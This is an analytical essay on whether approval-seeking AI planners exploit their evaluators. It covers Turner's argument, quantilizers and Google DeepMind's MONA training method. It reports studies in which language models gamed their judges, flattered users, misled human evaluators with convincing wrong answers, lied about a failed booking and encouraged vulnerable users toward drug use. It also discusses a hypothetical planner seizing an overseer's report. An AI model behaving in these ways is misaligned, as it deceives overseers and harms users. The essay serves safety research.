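Turner's argument also does not apply to every system that learns from ratings, because it criticises what designers intend the finished system to want. A person can reward a system each time it touches a diamond and end up with a system that wants diamonds rather than high ratings. The myopic training that Ngo and Shah debated does not specify what the finished system should want. Language models have since gamed their evaluators in experiments, though a model can do this without wanting high ratings for their own sake.

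### Why approval-directed agents are included

Christiano's Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating, so Turner's argument applies to him if he has enough actions to choose from. Turner granted that Arthur's search is far smaller because it covers single actions and not whole plans. He expected the problem to be fairly mild with a small set of actions, but serious once an action could be three paragraphs of English. If three paragraphs contain 200 words and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ possible actions (most of them gibberish), so the problem is much worse for an Arthur who writes advice than for one who moves chess pieces.

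Turner had been much more favourable in 2019, when he reviewed a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Russell's design has a machine learn human preferences while remaining uncertain about them, and Turner offered Hugh and Arthur as an example of a design that seemed more robust. He wrote that errors in predicting approval would almost certainly not produce behaviour adversarial to people. When a commenter objected that this design also has to define what it means for Hugh to consider something at length, Turner answered that mistakes in that definition would reduce the design's performance without causing disaster. He thought it critical that training didn't select Arthur's behaviour to maximize a signal.

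Turner's 2019 and 2022 positions concern different dangers. An agent that picks the best-rated action at each step has little reason to collect resources for later, which reassured Turner in 2019. But the agent is still maximizing the rating, and if the actions are complex enough, a single one can contain the whole deception. In 2022 he quoted the claim in *Approval directed agents* that an unexpectedly clever Arthur would merely waste some of his ability, and contrasted it with his new view.

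The best reply to Turner is still Christiano's internal approval, because Turner's argument assumes that the agent is searching for Hugh's errors, and Hugh could disapprove of that search. But Hugh would then have to judge the agent's thoughts as reliably as Turner's argument requires him to judge its plans.

### How much error a search picks up

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the statistical effect behind Turner's argument. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to choose one they have overestimated, even if their estimates are right on average. In the paper's example, which is reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect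 it to be worth, on average, 0.85 less than estimated.

In a planner's search, the true values also differ. Suppose each plan's true value and the overseer's error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rating is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The best of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best-rated of 10 plans has an expected rating of 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Half of that expected rating is error, because value and error contribute equally to the spread of ratings.

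| Plans compared | Expected rating of the chosen plan | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A larger search increases the error, as Turner says, but it also increases the true value of the chosen plan. The plan found by searching through 1,000 is about twice as good as the one found by searching through 10. An overseer who knows how reliable her ratings are can also correct for the error. Here she should halve every rating, which removes the disappointment and leaves the ranking unchanged.

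The correction does change the ranking if she rates some plans less reliably than others. The best estimate of a plan's true value is its rating multiplied by

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the error variance is 1 for a familiar plan and 9 for a strange one, she should multiply their ratings by 1/2 and 1/10. A familiar plan rated 2 is then worth 1 on average, and a strange plan rated 5 is worth 0.5.

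*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes something similar for language models that write N answers and keep the one with the highest score. The scorer may be reliable only on typical answers, so the method subtracts a penalty that is larger for less typical ones. In the delivery company example, such a penalty would lower the score of the opaque schedule as well as the scores of tricks. Turner also doubts that such corrections work when the search is very wide. They depend on the designers' estimates of where the ratings are unreliable, and a planner that searches widely enough will find plans for which those estimates are wrong.

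### When a high rating stops being good news

The reassuring part of the table depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed errors can remove the benefit altogether. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Let V be a plan's true value and X the error, and suppose someone picks a plan at random from those with a rating of at least t. If V and X are independent, X has a heavy tail of a slightly stricter kind and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, then

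E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

A plan with an extremely high rating therefore has no higher expected true value than one picked at random from all the plans.

To see why, take an overseer whose error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. A worthless plan needs an error above 100 to get a rating above 100, and a plan worth 1 needs an error above 99. The second event is only 2% more likely, so a rating above 100 hardly favours the better plan. With normal errors, a plan worth 1 is about 110 times as likely as a worthless one to get a rating above even 5. If true values follow a standard normal distribution, plans above various ratings have these average true values:

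| Rating above | True value, normal errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, demanding a higher rating makes the result worse throughout this range. Evaluation-child's discovery on the blackboard is a heavy-tailed error, rated 10 million on a scale where good behaviour gets an 8 or a 9.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then expected true value rises without limit as t increases. An overseer could make her errors light-tailed by capping her ratings at 10. But Turner points out that the planner must still choose among all the plans with the top rating. If one plan in a million gets a 10 by mistake and one in a billion deserves it, a planner that picks at random among the plans rated 10 will pick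 one that doesn't deserve it about 999 times out of 1,000.

Developers commonly train language models on a learned score while penalising KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much the two models' probability distributions differ. Heavy-tailed errors in the score can make this penalty ineffective too. Suppose a model gives a worthless answer with a score of 1 million once in every 10,000 replies and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 100, although hardly any of its behaviour has changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors there are always policies like this, with an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to 0 as one likes.

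They then looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open scorers for language models. The scores of 16,000 ordinary model replies looked roughly normal. Completely random text gave an ambiguous result for one scorer. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found only modest scores, on very improbable sequences. Using those sequences once in 100 replies would raise the average score by a few hundredths of a point. These results are mildly reassuring about the two scorers, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

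Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that training hard against small scorers lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the overseer rates all plans perfectly except those worth between −1 and 1, where she makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Her ratings are right on average at every level of true value, but a rating of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre plan and a large error than from a plan worth 10. The plans with the highest ratings are therefore almost all worth less than 1.

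Dependence can also make the chosen plan worse than a random one. Suppose that 999 plans in 1,000 are worth 1 and are rated exactly 1. The rest are worth −10, and the overseer rates each of them 20 or −40 with equal probability, so she is again right on average. A wide search will nearly always find a plan rated 20 and return it, even though it is worth −10. Turner's worry is closer to this case than to independent noise, because he expects plans that manipulate an evaluator to be bad for reasons connected to the manipulation.

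### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah accepted that anyone assessing an approval-seeking planner needs to consider Turner's argument, but he rejected the conclusion that designers should prefer value-child. In nearly every proposal he knew of, humans provide information about what is good, and that information influences which plans the system selects. This process can go wrong in any of these proposals, and a system that optimizes hard for something slightly wrong will produce bad outcomes. Turner had shown how this happens when the planner seeks high ratings, and Shah wanted value-child to get the same scrutiny.

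His example was "almost-value-child", whose mother tries to teach him to love hard work but teaches him to love difficult challenges instead. He enrols in harder and harder courses and his grades get worse. The diamond planner can go wrong in a similar way. A trainer might reward it for producing a picture of diamonds, thinking that they were real, and end up with a planner that aims to produce pictures. If the trainer rewards the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", the planner may later fill the universe with quartz. In both cases, the planner has learned a mistake that its overseer made during training, without trying to fool anyone.

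Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. A person who loves his mother doesn't need to love her in exactly the right way, and weakening one of a planner's many habits of seeking diamonds would leave the others in place. He thought an agent with Shah's present values would do about as well as one with the values Shah would reach after ideal reflection. Shah agreed with that comparison, but he was concerned about errors that point a planner at the wrong object, such as pictures, because the planner then pursues that object with all its ability.

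A commenter who defended Turner argued that approval-seeking adds a difficulty. Designers who want value-child only have to make the planner's choices depend on diamonds. Designers of an approval-seeking planner have to make its choices depend on the evaluator and also build an evaluator that the planner can't exploit. Shah replied that two small discrepancies can be better than one large one. He also doubted that value-child avoids the need for a good evaluator, since someone has to judge the planner's behaviour correctly to instil the right values.

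Shah illustrated this with a plan to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. An evaluator that sees only the finished plan is easy to deceive, while a planner acting on its own values knows what the DNA is for. He would therefore let the evaluator see the reasoning that produced the plan, or even the planner's whole training history. He thought a trainer would need the same information to instil good values, because otherwise she might unknowingly reward a harmful plan.

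The two children differ more in deployment. A trainer needs to judge value-child correctly only while she is instilling his values, whereas evaluation-child's evaluator must withstand every plan he ever considers, including those he thinks of after he has become much cleverer. Shah answered that becoming cleverer isn't obviously safe for value-child either, because he expected that several people would carelessly destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains. So value-child needs caution too, but Turner's comparison still partly holds, because only evaluation-child gains by finding a flaw in the evaluator.

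Shah thought it unclear which design was better. He expected most systems in the near to medium term to have goals of their own, even if people trained them with debate or iterated amplification. He thought those methods would help to instil good goals. Turner agreed that such training would produce systems with goals of their own, so he expected nobody to build true grader-optimizers. They still disagreed about how much of the existing theory would hold if researchers stopped assuming that systems would be grader-optimizers.

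### Rewarding the planner for a better overseer

An overseer can also use her ratings to get the planner to help her improve. In Shah's version, she rejects plans that make the planner much cleverer without a matching improvement in her own judgement, and approves plans that make her wiser or help her find her own mistakes. She doesn't need to settle her values in advance. If she can't decide whether she wants diamonds or sapphires, she can give the highest rating to a plan that helps her think about it, whereas a planner with a fixed desire for diamonds would have no reason to help her reconsider.

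The commenter on Turner's side pointed out that the planner will propose a plan that strengthens the overseer only if she rates it higher than every plan that would trick her. Shah accepted this condition but didn't see how it counted against his position. The condition seems important in practice. Suppose the delivery company's overseer rates a thorough audit of her past decisions at 9.5. The planner will propose the audit if the best trick it can find is the persuasive plan, rated 9, but not if it also finds a trick rated 10.

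The proposal is therefore most useful early, when the planner can't yet find tricks better than honest improvements, and each improvement may put more tricks out of reach. Turner had considered improving the planner and overseer together and doubted that the overseer would stay ahead. People usually find it easier to check a plan than to devise one, but he thought this stops being true when the author knows how the checker works and writes the plan to suit her. He gave about a 95% chance that developers will not train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter.

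### Considering only a few plans

Turner's other remedy was to stop comparing every possible plan. People rarely consider more than a handful, and he says he considers three at most. One commenter suggested that a sensible planner would also predict the results of its method for choosing plans. It would expect an exhaustive search to return a plan that fools its own judgement, so it would choose another method. This works for a planner that wants diamonds, but one that wants high ratings would make the same prediction and treat it as a reason to search exhaustively.

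Shah objected that a short list isn't necessarily safe, since the planner had to find those two or three plans somehow. With the normal distributions above, the best-rated of three random plans has an expected rating of 1.2. But if each of the three is already the best-rated of 1,000 candidates the planner considered earlier, the final choice is the best of 3,000, and its expected rating is about 5, half of which is error. The same selection can be hidden in training, because a network that learned to write highly rated plans may produce a single plan that reflects millions of earlier comparisons.

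Dai added that limited search doesn't protect people very well, since they invent cults and destructive ideologies while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society would presumably have to search about as much as a society does. He also worried that a planner that searched less would lose to competitors that searched more. Turner thought the opposite, because an exhaustive search wastes effort on producing deceptive plans and then on resisting them.

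### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Quantilizers limit the search in a way that allows a proof. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents them as a safer alternative to maximizing expected utility. Jessica Taylor, the researcher who proposed them, gives the example of a maximizer told to make money on the stock market, which it would do without regard for whether it caused a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a competent person might write. It ranks those plans by a score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely each is under the base distribution. If q is 0.01, it picks from the best 1%.

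No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So for any harm c(a) that is never negative, whether or not the designers have thought of it,

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

If a person would write a disastrous plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 will choose one at most once in 10,000. Taylor showed that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Picking the best of n random plans from the same distribution has a similar guarantee, since no plan becomes more than n times as likely. Under the normal distributions used above, the methods compare as follows:

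| Method | Expected rating | True value | Largest increase in any plan's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 10 times |
| Best of 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 100 times |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 100 times |
| Best of 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1,000 times |

The table also shows that when q is very small, the guarantee allows a very large increase in the probability of harm. Designers must make q that small to find plans that people would hardly ever write, and the opaque schedule may be one of those plans.

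The guarantee also weakens when the system makes many choices. If it picks from the top 12.5% in each of two decisions, a given pair of actions can become 64 times as likely, compared with 8 times for a single action. Taylor imagined a system that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin flip as its base distribution. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. No single trade can become more than twice as likely as under the coin flip, but the right sequence of trades could spell out the code of a dangerous AI. Quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't lead the system to that sequence, so the example shows only that limits on single choices can't guarantee the safety of the whole.

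Most importantly, the designers need a distribution they can trust. Turner asked where it would come from and doubted that random plans would work. A language model that imitates human authors is an obvious candidate, but selecting its most impressive answers may favour answers in which it imitates something else, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Taylor noted that even ordinary human actions may have large good and bad effects that cancel out on average. A quantilizer could multiply the bad effects without preserving the good ones.

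The delivery company could use its dispatchers' proposals as the base distribution and have the planner pick from the 1% that the overseer would rate highest. Dispatchers almost never write a bizarre plan that hypnotises her, so the planner would be very unlikely to pick one. This would do little to stop it from picking the weak plan in persuasive prose. If 5% of the dispatchers' proposals are like that and she rates them all at 9, they could fill the top 1%.

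## 2024–2026: What language models trained on approval have done to their evaluators

Training a planner on the overseer's ratings could also reinforce weak but persuasive plans, since such plans are fairly common and she rates them highly. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin found that they could predict which bad answer training would reinforce by considering both how often the model gave it and how often its judge accepted it.

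Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a second model judged its answer correct. Such judges accept some absurd answers, and one accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. Before each run, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model gave each of 14 such answers and how often the judge accepted it. They used these rates to calculate each answer's exposure, the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step. The model gave 256 answers at each step, so an answer that it gave 2% of the time and the judge accepted 60% of the time would have an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.

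The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the answer with the highest exposure, although in six of them the judge accepted a different answer more readily. Judges with higher average accuracy weren't necessarily harder to exploit. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs. That judge was built from a model with 93.3% accuracy, which was exploited as a judge in only one run because it accepted fewer of these particular answers.

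The untrained model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues first added some to its training examples. Runs without this preparation showed no exploitation. The experiment shows which flaw training finds once a model already gives some of these answers, but not how often ordinary training finds one.

A judge that reasons before scoring can make the problem harder to notice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a strong model as a reference judge, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and then trained language models against the smaller judges. When a smaller judge scored without reasoning, its scores for the trained model kept rising while the reference judge's scores eventually fell, an obvious warning sign. When the smaller judge reasoned first, both sets of scores rose.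 But the trained models had learned to avoid the task and to include text that persuaded judges this was appropriate, even though the judges' instructions prohibited answers written to get high scores.

The trick also worked on a different judge in a public benchmark, where a model with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above much stronger models. A developer using a second judge to check the first would have concluded that the model had become an excellent writer.

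### Flattery and where it comes from

People have weaknesses as judges too. One is a liking for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users and flatter them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini different instructions and measured how it behaved:

| Instructions | Agrees with the user's stated opinion | Accuracy when the user pushes back |
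|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Across two studies, 398 people each used one of these versions, or a mildly flattering one, to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the one with no special instructions, so frankness lowered ratings more clearly than extra flattery raised them. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

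Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most of the sycophancy of current models was there before they were trained on such ratings. Developers usually train a model first on ordinary text, then on example answers, and then on preferences, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. Yang and colleagues tested three families of open models after each stage, using three benchmarks. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had afterwards. One family's largest rise on questions of opinion, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers that could be checked automatically.

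This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy in these models, but it doesn't rule out a role for approval. Many of the example answers were written by larger models that had themselves been through preference training. In all three families, the preferred answers also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. The preference methods used here learn from a fixed collection of pairs, so the models couldn't learn from a rater's reactions to new answers.

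The measurements also have weaknesses. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one of the three benchmarks, cites a finding that sycophancy scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also repeats the criticism that researchers typically use automated judges of sycophancy without checking them against people's perceptions.

### Evaluators who became worse at finding errors

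The most direct evidence that approval training can make people worse at evaluating a model comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are now very old. The paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a score meant to imitate people's ratings. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

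Wen and colleagues then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten. Approval rose in every case, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
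|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scorer trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, scorer trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers than the earlier version, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on a few tests they wrote themselves, and faulty programs often passed them all. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the earlier model's program failed the evaluators' first test.

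No person rated those programs during training. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed in a pilot study that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Training on this imitation of human checking was enough to produce programs that got past real people.

Carelessness doesn't explain the results, since programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. But the study covers only two tasks with short time limits, and evaluators given a day for each program might have done much better.

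### Models that picked out persuadable users

The model in Wen's study had no information about individual evaluators, so it could learn only tricks that worked on people in general. A model trained on feedback from its own users can adapt to each of them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

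In one setting, users told a chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a few gave good ratings to encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed nothing unusual about this model.

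In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Adding safety training data didn't work much better. Even when that data made up 75% of the total, the chatbot that talked with the vulnerable users remained harmful, although its scores on safety benchmarks improved.

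The conversations lasted only one or two steps, and the chatbot that encouraged drug use earned its rating with a single reply, so even myopic training can produce this kind of manipulation. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training. A user who rated the booking after arriving at the airport would presumably have rated it lower, and researchers have since tried using hindsight ratings to reduce sycophancy.

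Language models simulated the users in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reactions were unrealistic. The result for the 2% makes this less of a problem, since it requires only a few real people to behave like the simulated ones.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

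OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

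Training pushed the model towards answers that users liked, and the trial then measured whether users liked them, so a model that had learned to flatter was likely to pass. The testers' doubts were more useful evidence than the trial results because they came from a different kind of judgement.

OpenAI first said, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. The episode doesn't show whether he was right, because OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't say how much each contributed to the sycophancy.

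### Selection, aiming at the rating, or plain error

Evaluators sometimes make mistakes whatever a model does, and training may reinforce answers that happen to benefit from those mistakes. A more worrying possibility is that the model represents whoever is rating it and works out what would earn a high rating.

Naveed and Fain's participants may have preferred the less accurate assistants simply by mistake, since nobody had trained those assistants on the participants' ratings. Simple mistakes can't explain why the same group of people in Wen and colleagues' study misjudged more of the model's answers after it was trained. That result depended on the evaluators' weaknesses, but training made the model better at exploiting them.

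Selection by training is the best-supported explanation. Lyu and colleagues used two frequencies to predict which flaw a model would exploit first, without assuming anything about its motives. The model had typically received several hundred undeserved rewards for an answer before that answer became common. Selection can also explain why a chatbot picked out vulnerable users, since encouragement earned good ratings only in conversations with them.

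There is some evidence that models also reason about their raters. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that as training progressed, OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they were being graded or overseen. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes tests designed to reveal whether a model seeks reward. In roughly a quarter to a third of samples, the models searched for traces of the grader, and did so more often late in training than early.

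A model's search for its grader doesn't reveal the motive behind it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing system that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. To separate motives that usually produce the same behaviour, the researchers give a model conflicting beliefs about what its grader and other parties want, and see whose wishes it follows. Even then, they can rarely say with confidence that a model went against the grader because it had recognised a test.

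Others doubt that models aim at ratings at all. In an online discussion titled *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic argues that Anthropic's Opus is acting on a trained urge, because it won't change its behaviour even when doing so would obviously please the user or a naive judge. The evidence from Williams and colleagues' models is mixed. The models' written reasoning sometimes described manipulating a user, but nearly always presented this as being for the user's own good. The researchers suspected that the models were rationalising behaviour that training had already rewarded.

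Designers of a planner that explicitly searches for approval don't have to settle this dispute, because they have made a high rating its aim. Turner's argument applies to such a planner directly. The experiments are still evidence about evaluators' mistakes, but a search can exploit rarer mistakes than training can. Suppose the delivery planner writes a certain trick once in 10,000 plans, and the overseer always gives it a 10. At 256 plans per training step, the trick's exposure is about 0.03. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, which lasted 300 steps, no answer with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. But a planner that generates 10,000 plans and picks the best-rated one needs to find the trick only once, and it has a 63% chance of doing so.

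If models are already sycophantic before preference training, as Yang and colleagues' results suggest, omitting that stage won't keep flattering plans out of the candidates. A search for plans that win approval would then find them without further training.

### What people check before they approve a plan

In most of these experiments, people or models judged finished answers. Developers who use software agents, which write and change code largely by themselves, often have to judge a plan first. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they do this. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

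Before letting an agent start, these developers looked at how data would flow through the program and how its main parts would fit together. They checked that the agent had chosen the right approach where several were possible, and asked it to justify decisions such as using two classes (units of code) instead of one. Many also broke the work into pieces small enough to test separately, which made each piece easier to judge.

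They had more trouble with what a plan left out. Experienced developers take requirements such as security and ease of maintenance for granted, but an agent may ignore them unless someone writes them down. One participant imagined asking an agent for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent would build exactly that, but a good programmer would realise that the user also needs to set the length of the stop. Developers couldn't always tell in advance how much detail an agent would need.

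Several evaluators treated a plan they had approved as a reliable account of what the agent then did. One said they just looked at the plan and didn't care what happened in between. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at it usually only skimmed. The theory of approval-directed agents mostly leaves this weakness aside because it assumes that the system carries out the action the overseer has rated. If an agent departs from its plan, the overseer's approval doesn't cover what the agent did.

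Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, a kind of check that Wen and colleagues' programming model had learned to pass with incorrect code. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though agreement is little help if both make the same mistake.

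Some developers were much stricter. One approved every line that went into a larger system, and another checked an agent's changes to existing code more closely than a colleague's. The interviews show that reviewers adjust their effort to the stakes, but not how many faults get through. The tasks were also fairly small, and a plan for weeks of work would be harder to check.

Reviewers who face too many requests may stop reading them. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call this "approval fatigue" and describe users who click "approve" by reflex. They recommend automatically blocking dangerous actions and allowing low-risk ones, and asking a person only about the rest. They don't measure how common reflexive approval is, or how much more carefully people read when they get fewer requests.

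## 2025: Optimizing one step at a time for far-sighted approval

Developers who approve an agent's plan and then stop watching have no control over the steps that follow. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In MONA, the overseer judges every step, and the agent learns about each step only from that judgement. Shah, the senior author, had defended myopic training against Ngo five years earlier.

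The paper compares the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Much research on overseeing capable systems tries to widen that area, while MONA tries to keep the agent within it by rewarding a step for its future benefits only if the overseer can foresee them. If this works, the overseer doesn't have to catch the agent misbehaving, which the team expects people to become unable to do reliably.

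### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

Farquhar and colleagues define a single-step reward hack as an undesired action that earns a high reward. In a multi-step hack, the agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy with at least two necessary steps. The delivery planner's logging change takes one step, while its scheme to take over the overseer's monthly report and then move the cut-off for late parcels takes several. Writing the report gains the planner little unless it also moves the cut-off, which it can't do until it controls the report.

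The definition of a step is partly a matter of convention. In the paper, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, such as a user's reply, so a chatbot's whole answer is one step, even if it is several pages long.

The team considers multi-step hacks more dangerous than single-step ones because an early step can disable the checks on later ones, and because a long sequence can lead to situations nobody has seen before. A single step leaves less room for either problem, and designers can limit what it can do. But chatbots have encouraged drug use in a single reply. Reducing multi-step hacks to single-step ones therefore helps only if designers have some other way to handle single steps.

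### Where the foresight comes from

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes r(s, a) + E[v(s′)], the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Myopic optimization drops the second term, and MONA puts the overseer's forecast in its place:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is her approval of the action, given before she sees what it leads to.

Both ordinary training and MONA look ahead, but they get their foresight from different places. Ordinary training tries things out and passes later rewards back to whatever came before them, whether or not anybody understands the connection. Under MONA, a step gets credit for its future benefits only if the overseer expects them. Suppose the delivery planner has two options in week one (the figures are invented, and nothing is discounted):

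| First step | Reward this week | Later reward it leads to | Overseer's estimate of its later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up the address list | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Take over the lateness report | 1 | 12 | 1 |

The 12 comes from later moving the cut-off. Ordinary training compares a total of 4 for cleaning up the addresses with 13 for taking over the report, so it reinforces the latter. Purely myopic training compares 0 with 1 and does the same, because it gives no credit for preparation. MONA compares 4 with 2, so the planner cleans up the addresses. Taking over the report gets little credit because the overseer thinks it would only save her a little time, not because she has detected a plot.

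### What the agent has a reason to influence

The paper's Theorem 3.1 states this in terms of incentives. It uses a causal influence diagram, which has arrows showing what affects what and marks some items as utilities, the things the agent's training counts. An agent choosing an action has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to a utility. Under ordinary training, one such path is

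a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → r₃

The first action affects the state at step 1, which affects the states at steps 2 and 3, which determine the third reward. That reward counts towards the first action's score, so the agent has an incentive to control everything on the path. Under MONA, the only paths that end in a utility are

a₁ → s₁ → r₁

a₁ → s₁ → A₁

where A₁ is the approval for the first step. The theorem says that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state, the present reward and the present approval, but no later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them, up to the end of the task. The first action still affects later states under MONA, but no arrow leads from them back to anything that counts.

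The proof takes only a few lines given the diagram, so the theorem applies only to setups that the diagram describes accurately. If the overseer waits to see step 3 before she rates step 1, the diagram gains an arrow from s₃ to A₁ and the incentive returns. The theorem also doesn't cover Ngo's worry about manipulative novels, where the harm reaches the overseer through her own forecast, because the diagram treats that forecast as part of her present approval.

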